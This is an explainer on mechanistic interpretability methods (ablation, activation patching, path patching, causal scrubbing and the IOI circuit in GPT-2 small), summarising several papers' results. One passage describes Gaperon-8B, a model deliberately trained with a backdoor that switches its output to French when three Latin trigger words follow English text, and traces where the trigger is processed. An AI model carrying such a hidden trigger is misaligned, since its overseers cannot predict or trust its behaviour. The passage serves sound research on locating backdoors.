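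The other assumption fails when the component is necessary for the task but not specific to it. A component is necessary for a task if removing it lowers performance on that task, and specific to the task if removing it leaves other tasks unaffected. Suppose that removing head A lowers accuracy on IOI by 40 points but doesn't affect verb agreement, while removing head B lowers accuracy on both tasks by 40 points. Both heads are necessary for IOI, but only A could be specific to it. The large activations in LLaMA2-7B are like head B, since zeroing them ruins the model's predictions on any text.

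A component can also be too narrow to explain a task. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a neuron that responds to the word "dog". Removing it may make the model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after "dog", but this would not explain much about how the model handles agreement in general. They conclude that ablations that ignore the input have high recall and low precision, meaning they find most of the relevant components along with many irrelevant ones.

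### How far controls help

The usual remedy for abnormal states is to take replacement values from real prompts, but the IOI results suggest that this is not enough by itself. For the median component, resampled values did more damage relative to optimal ablation than averages did, even though they all came from real prompts. Matching the prompts helped much more, and the remaining loss was close to that of optimal ablation. This may be partly because, as Li and Janson point out, a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can still carry information useful for the task.

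More elaborate interventions also often produce unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports them across a wide range of methods and finds that they can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the network responds in that region of activation space. An unusual activation is therefore a reason to check a result, but not enough to reject it.

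Matched prompts also filter out general-purpose components whose output is the same on both prompts, but not those whose output varies with the prompt. A head that copies any earlier name would output "Mary" in one run and "Alice" in the other, so it would look critical for IOI even if it did the same thing in every text containing names. An adder in the microprocessor likewise produces different results in different games.

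Researchers can address this problem with control tasks, where they remove the same component and measure performance on a different task. Using the three games as controls for one another showed that 1,560 transistors were not specific to any of them. The 186 transistors that stopped only one game passed the same test, but they weren't specific either. A control task can expose a general-purpose part only if the task uses that part, so the most useful controls share as many steps as possible with the original task. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues observe that researchers seldom measure selectivity because they assume that a small and faithful circuit will also be selective.

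Repeating the removals on a second dataset for the same task is a weaker control. Michel and colleagues did this with text from other domains and found a correlation above 0.5 between a head's effects on the two datasets. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important. The correlation does show that the ranking was not an accident of one test set. But both datasets tested the same ability, so it can't distinguish a head specific to translation from one that the model needs for any text.

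Removing randomly chosen components for comparison shows whether any damage of that extent would have had the same effect. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison by zeroing an equal number of activations of ordinary size, which did no harm. Their control did not match the size of the change, because setting an activation of 2,557 to zero alters the residual stream far more than setting one of 0.2 to zero. A control for size would have to change ordinary activations by about 2,500 too. Even then, it would show only that the chosen activations matter more than others, not which tasks they matter for.

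## Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a model's activations on one prompt with its activations on a second, matched prompt. Because the researcher writes the second prompt, they can choose what information to change and what to leave alone. Replacing activations with values from matched prompts also did the least unrelated damage of the standard ablations that Li and Janson compared.

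### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose what to patch, such as the outputs of the MLP layers.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those outputs.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one output with the saved one from the same layer and token position.
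5. Measure the change in the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
6. Repeat for every other output.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. For GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time takes 156 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus one ordinary run on each prompt. Patching each of these components separately at every position of a 15-token prompt would take 2,340 patched runs.

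The second prompt determines what the search can find. Activations from "The Louvre is in" show where the model handles the landmark. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where it represents the prompt's language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact about the Colosseum to give.

To compare components, researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

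recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from 0 to 1 has a recovery of 25%.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* to study Gaperon-8B, a model deliberately trained with a backdoor that makes it continue in French when three particular Latin words follow an English text. Their metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Restoring the output of the last MLP layer recovered 62% of the gap. In the early layers, where the model combines the trigger words, no single head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. As a control, they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, and the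 effects of all 128 heads they had tested fell to nearly zero.

A search that tested only single heads with a 5% threshold would have missed this entire early stage. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to heads or neurons.

### Why the direction of the swap matters

Either prompt can supply the saved activations. Noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. To show why the two results can differ, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that receives signals from components A and B. In the table, 1 means that C produces the behaviour.

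| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both signals clean and corrupts one of them. In the AND arrangement, corrupting either signal drops C from 1 to 0, so noising finds both A and B. In the OR arrangement, C stays at 1 because the other signal is still clean, so noising finds neither.

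Denoising starts with both signals corrupted and restores one. In the AND arrangement, C stays at 0 because it requires both signals, so denoising finds neither A nor B. In the OR arrangement, either clean signal raises C to 1, so denoising finds both. The interaction from the four-run comparison is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

Transformers can contain both arrangements. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that can each do the same job behave like an OR gate. Running the search in both directions covers these simple cases, but not every combination of them. Suppose the model produces the behaviour if A and B are both clean or if D and E are both clean. Corrupting any one of the four leaves the other pair intact, and restoring any one leaves its partner corrupted, so neither search would find any of them.

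A successful denoising result is also easy to overinterpret. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas restoring the neuron works because the model computed its saved value from clean inputs. The neuron is sufficient to restore the answer, although it performs only the last step.

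### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this use of mediation analysis in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, which in this example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

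The experiments measured an indirect effect by running the model on the "nurse" prompt but giving one component the value it had on the "man" prompt. They measured the direct effect by running the model on the "man" prompt but keeping the component at its "nurse" value. They covered five sizes of GPT-2, and later other models, with two kinds of component.

To test neurons, meaning single entries of the vector at the profession word, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. To test attention heads, they used two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. Here the intervention changes "she" to "he". They overwrote the attention weights rather than the heads'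 outputs, which changed how much each head drew from each word, but the content it drew still came from the original prompt.

Winobias supplied 160 suitable examples for development and 130 for testing, and Winogender supplied 44. For the main results, Vig and colleagues dropped examples with a negative total effect, then dropped the quarter of the remaining examples with the smallest total effect. This left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The findings about attention heads therefore apply to sentences on which the model is clearly biased.

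In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. Vig and colleagues chose the heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. In one example, one of the three strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words after it, and the third to the other candidate. In a version of the model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

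Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so changing all 144 combines contributions in both directions.

Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' individual effects differed from the effect of changing all heads together by only 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, a difference that Vig and colleagues attributed to synergy.

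Part of this contrast may come from the metric. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so components that add to the logit difference multiply the ratio. Suppose ten neurons each multiply it by 1.6. Each has an effect of 0.6 on its own, and the ten effects sum to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.6^10, or about 110, which is an effect of 109. The neurons would look strongly synergistic even though their contributions to the logit difference only add up.

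For the sentences used to study attention heads, the effects were so small that adding them gives nearly the same answer as multiplying them. For example, two increases of 10% give 20% when added and 21% when multiplied. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other metrics, but the alternatives they describe do not include the logit difference.

The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The evidence from BERT and similar models was mixed. In the large version of BERT, whether a few heads stood out depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the possible continuations.

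### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built on this work in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), then restored clean activations and measured the probability of the right answer.

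They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% without noise and 8.47% with it, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at only the last subject token at layer 15 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Their appendix, however, gives a restored probability of 15.0% at about the same place, a gain of only 6.5 points. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from the final vector there.

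Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Restoring a single MLP layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Their results therefore identify a range of layers rather than any one layer.

To test whether the information passes through the MLP layers, they restored the residual stream at one layer while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The experiment measures a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, and its results support the view that the middle MLP layers add something the model needs.

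Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts in one of these layers. The average pattern has exceptions. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player", rather than the last token of the subject.

### Predicting the result of a swap

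Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same operation from a different theory, which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they call it an interchange intervention. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, then checks whether a swap changes the network's output as the hypothesis predicts.

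Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the sum at a location L, and then adds z. It outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3). The researcher saves the activation at L from a run on (4, 5, 6) and writes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the network doesn't use this information from L, and 15 would suggest that L already held the sum of all three numbers. A change in the output is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis.

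Geiger and colleagues applied this test to a fine-tuned BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network. Both judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The sentences contain words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known set of logical rules determines the answer. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and the LSTM got 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT works out the relation between matching phrases, such as "happy baker" and "baker", and uses it to reach its answer.

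Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that a network had answered correctly and swapped activations between every ordered pair, a million swaps per location. For each phrase, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the network's answer. For almost every type of phrase, BERT had a much larger set than the LSTM. The match was still partial, so they limit their explanation to the examples in those sets.

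They also compared the swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes could predict the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps had the expected effect at only a few. An activation can contain information that the network never uses, and a probe cannot show whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later gives a general definition of interchange interventions and includes a version for information spread over several variables.

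### Noise or another prompt

Meng and colleagues used noise for the corrupted run, while Vig and colleagues changed a word. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much this choice matters. They made 145 matched pairs from prompts in Meng and colleagues' dataset, like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and repeated the search in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers with both kinds of corruption.

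With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When another landmark was substituted instead, the peak nearly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the more concentrated result.

Zhang and Nanda also tested Meng and colleagues' practice of restoring several layers at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the peak measures the effect of the whole window, and they recommend trying single layers first.

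For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results when the metric is the probability of the right name, and compares them with the main groups of heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

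| Heads in the hand-traced circuit | Found with token replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (copy the right name to the output) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers (lower the right name's score) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads (turn name movers away from the repeated name) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate-token heads (detect the repetition) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
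| Induction heads (also help detect the repetition) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the thirteen heads, but the two sets differed. Most of the name movers were missing because Zhang and Nanda had corrupted only the repeated name. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every combination of corruption and metric found all three name movers. Changing only the repeated name reveals how the model determines which name to output, whereas changing the first two also reveals where it processes the names themselves.

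### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of metric affects where facts appear to be located. For their factual prompts, they summed the effects of restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token and divided by the same sum for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
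| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Patching the last subject token has by far the largest effect on probability, whether the prompt is corrupted with noise or by token replacement. If the effect is measured by logit difference instead, that token is only slightly ahead of the others with token replacement and falls behind with noise. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, so their emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on the metric.

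Equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. With all other logits fixed, adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. A component can therefore look more important just because the run was already close to the right answer.

Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. A denoising experiment starts from the corrupted prompt, where the right answer may already be very unlikely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Their detection threshold was an effect of about −0.027, and they missed one of the two negative name movers because its effect was only −0.022. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability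 was 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They detected both using logit difference, which has no lower limit. Noising should suffer less from this problem, because removing a negative head from a clean run raises the probability of the right answer, which still has room to increase, but Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model often gives the wrong answer a high score. The damage may lower that score and so increase the logit difference, without making the right answer more likely. They trust logit difference more than any other single metric, but recommend calculating several metrics and checking each answer's score separately.

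### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

Noise creates embeddings that no text would produce, and Zhang and Nanda looked for signs that this disrupts the model. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second name only switched the roles of the two names. Adding noise split the attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

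The disruption also made restoring activations less effective. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. By some metrics, noise also made a helpful first-layer head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Apart from that head, all the heads found with noise had the role Wang and colleagues had given them. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible.

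A patched run is unnatural even when both prompts are real, because one clean component operates among corrupted ones. In Gaperon-8B, restoring single MLP layers in the middle of the model moved the output away from French, with recoveries between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues think these values are an artefact of the mismatch between the restored layer and its surroundings. This is plausible, but the values could also come from layers that really lower the scores of French words, and restoring single layers can't show which explanation is right.

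In 2023, Makelov and colleagues raised the related objection that a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway. The risk is greatest when a researcher replaces only part of an activation. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", but later layers don't use it. The second strongly affects the answer but is 0 on both prompts. The component therefore outputs (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John", and plays no part in choosing between them.

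Now suppose the researcher swaps only the output's component along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase equally. Moving the "John" output to the "Mary" value along this direction adds 1 to each number, giving (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the name in the model's normal computation.

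Swapping the whole output avoids the error, because (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0) and the second number stays at 0. The objection is therefore weaker against patching whole heads and MLP layers than against patching selected directions within them.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures how often unnatural states result from three methods that change activations more selectively: shifting them by the average difference between two groups, rebuilding them from learned features with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions. With all three, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. This happened even when the interventions changed the model's behaviour as intended, so a successful patch is not evidence that the patched state was natural.

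## Testing single connections, and a circuit traced by hand

Patching a component shows that its output matters, but not which later components use it. Every later component reads the residual stream, so a corrupted output reaches all of them and changes their outputs in turn. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same under component patching. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal.

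Path patching can distinguish these arrangements. The researcher changes what one component (the sender) passes to a chosen later component (the receiver), while the rest of the model still gets the sender's original output. If C changes when only C gets A's corrupted output, A affects C directly. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any number of paths.

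### Sender and receiver

To test whether one attention head affects another, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its corrupted output and holding every other head at its clean output. Save the query, key or value that the receiver computes in this run.
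4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's query, key or value with the saved one, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third run stops the corrupted signal from reaching the receiver through them. It also stops the receiver's change from spreading through later heads to the output, so a fourth run is necessary.

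The first two runs can be reused for every sender. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers therefore takes at most 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs per pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, so each step back through the model takes about 58,000 runs.

They did not freeze the MLP layers, so their "direct" effect includes signals that pass through those layers. Eight MLP layers lie between a head in layer 0 and a head in layer 8. The signal can pass through or skip each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 routes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the stricter test, which changes only the sender's own term in the receiver's input, "edge patching".

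### Components, connections and whole paths

A connection can belong to several paths, because the signal can reach the sender in different ways. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network. In a numerical version of their example, the first component doubles the input x, and the second adds x to the doubled value and squares the sum. The network's output is x plus the outputs of both components, which is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 for x = 1 and 0 for x = 0.

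Four paths lead from the input to the output. To change one without affecting the others, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network so that each path starts from its own copy of the input:

output = a + 2b + (c + 2d)²

With all four copies set to 1, the output is still 12. Setting some of them to 0 corrupts only the paths that start at those copies.

| Part corrupted | Copies set to 0 | Output |
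|---|---|---|
| Doubler (component) | b and d | 2 |
| Doubler → output (connection) | b | 10 |
| Squarer → output (connection) | c and d | 3 |
| Input → squarer → output (path) | c | 7 |
| Input → doubler → squarer → output (path) | d | 4 |

Two paths run through the connection from the squarer to the output. Corrupting one lowers the output by 5 and corrupting the other lowers it by 8, but corrupting both lowers it by only 9, so path effects, like component effects, are not always additive.

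The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, because a signal can pass through or skip each layer. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a signal can skip attention or pass through one of 12 heads, then skip or pass through the MLP. That makes (13 × 2)^12, or about 95 quadrillion, paths, even without separating token positions or the query, key and value inputs.

Nobody can test all of these one by one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead state a hypothesis that names the important paths. They feed the clean prompt to those paths and the same corrupted prompt to all the others, then measure how far the output moves. The method needs only two inputs, and the software can calculate any repeated part of the network once and reuse it. They score a hypothesis by

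proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change with no path treated as important).

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head raises the score of "athan". In the standard explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "athan" is marked as following "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

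Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this explanation on a two-layer model with no MLP layers. A score of 0% meant doing no better than corrupting every path through the two induction heads, and 100% meant matching the full model's loss on every token. The standard explanation scored 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also read current-token information that had passed through first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and letting them match up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to favour any token that had already appeared, whatever came before it. Adding the paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

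A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority explains the output perfectly, even though the remaining components also vote.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information flows but not what that information represents. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a stricter test that covers both. The researcher first specifies which feature of the input each important component computes. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a component's activation with its activation on any other input that has the same value of that feature should preserve the model's performance.

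Suppose a model receives three numbers, and we hypothesize that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both inputs start with a number above 3. The third number shouldn't matter, so it can come from a random input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and, in a single run, makes every kind of replacement the hypothesis permits.

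Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance. The full version, which combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run, preserved 72%. For induction in a two-layer model, the standard explanation preserved 35% of performance, and a refined one preserved 86%.

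These induction scores are higher than those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but the two are not comparable. Redwood Research used only text where induction was likely to help and compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used ordinary text and averaged the size of the errors on each token, so they could not cancel.

The amount of computation grows because the algorithm draws new inputs along every route. If two later components use the same earlier one, the algorithm computes it twice, on different inputs. In a hypothesis with two components per layer, each taking input from both components in the layer below, the number of computations doubles with every layer and reaches 2^12 = 4,096 after twelve layers. A member of the team confirmed in a comment that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Miller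 and colleagues left tests on whole paths out of their experiments and say such tests are often intractable.

Even this test can accept a false explanation. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an explanation that ignores components working against the right answer. One of the researchers later wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with practical tasks such as finding inputs where the model fails.

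### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for heads that directly affect the output of GPT-2 small, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. Their corrupted prompts were the ones with three unrelated names. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The example sentence below is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

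**From the output to the name movers.** Corrupting the direct connection from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output sharply lowered the logit difference. At the final "to", these heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrices that turn a head's input into its output, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. The paper suggests that these negative name movers may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

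**From the name movers to the S-inhibition heads.** The next search was for heads that influence the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a strong effect. Corrupting all four connections made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These four heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, or subject, so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads.

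Wang and colleagues then tested what information these heads send by patching in their outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The normal logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name information reduced it to 1.77, while reversing the position information reduced it to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The heads mostly send information about which position the name movers should not attend to, and only partly about which name to avoid.

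**From the S-inhibition heads to the detectors.** The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the information that the name is a repeat must already be there. Path patching into their values identified four heads that act at that position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, as induction heads do. A search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less distinct attention patterns.

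An induction head depends on an earlier head to record, at the word after "John", that "John" came before it. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at that word identified two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the preceding token, so they are called previous-token heads.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | mark it as coming after "John" |
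| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | find the first "John" by means of the mark |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | turn name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lower the score of "Mary" |

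These 18 heads and eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are removed, make up the circuit's 26 heads. The circuit drops the repeated name and outputs the other.

Patching whole components could have identified many of these heads as important, but it would not have shown how they are connected. For instance, it would show that corrupting the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference, but not whether those heads affect the output directly or through other heads. Path patching shows that they act through the name movers' queries. It also shows the order of the groups, since each uses the output of the one before it.

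Most of these heads seem to be general-purpose rather than specific to the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues gave the model random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the same token.

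### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit against three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M. K is a set of heads to remove from the circuit, so C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K.

| Criterion | Requirement |
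|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The gap between F(M) and F(C) is small. |
| Completeness | For every K, the gap between F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) is small. |
| Minimality | For every head v in C, there is some K without v such that removing v from C∖K changes F considerably. |

The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but later work disputes how robust that figure is. Miller and colleagues point out that the test ablated heads, although the circuit specifies connections between heads. The test kept all connections among the 26 heads intact, including those the proposed circuit excludes, so the figure is weak evidence that the proposed connections are right.

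A faithful circuit can also leave out part of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that each solve the task, so either one is faithful by itself. If K is the whole first circuit, removing K from that circuit leaves nothing, but the model without K still solves the task using the second circuit. This large gap in performance shows that the first circuit is incomplete.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built up K one head at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit must therefore be missing something, but Wang and colleagues could not tell what from such mixed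 sets.

They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three less distinct heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would be the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone. But tests that removed random subsets or whole groups of heads easily showed it to be incomplete, while the larger circuit passed them. Both circuits failed the targeted search by similar amounts.

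Minimality requires that every head in the circuit contribute to the result. Removing a head from the intact circuit may have little effect because another head does the same work, so researchers can first remove a set K of other heads. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing 7.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a drop equal to 19% of the full model's 3.56. Every head passed a threshold of 1% on this measure, but for two of the backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41. Since K can differ for each head, passing doesn't prove that no smaller circuit would suffice. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned requirements like these into statistical tests for six published circuits.

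If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. The model then scored "John" above the correct answer, "Mary", in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

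### Decisions the method leaves open

Path patching measures the effect of each connection, but the researcher decides where to search and which effects are large enough to keep. Wang and colleagues traced only the name movers' queries. They left out the values because the heads seemed to just copy names, and the keys because "Mary" appears too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a measurement. They chose the eight backup heads using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary.

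The group names are also interpretations. Path patching showed that head 3.0 affects the S-inhibition heads' values, but calling it a duplicate-token head depends on its attention pattern and on the tests with random tokens. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for further checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Another choice was to treat only attention heads as parts of the circuit. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. These layers therefore do something essential that the 26 heads don't explain.

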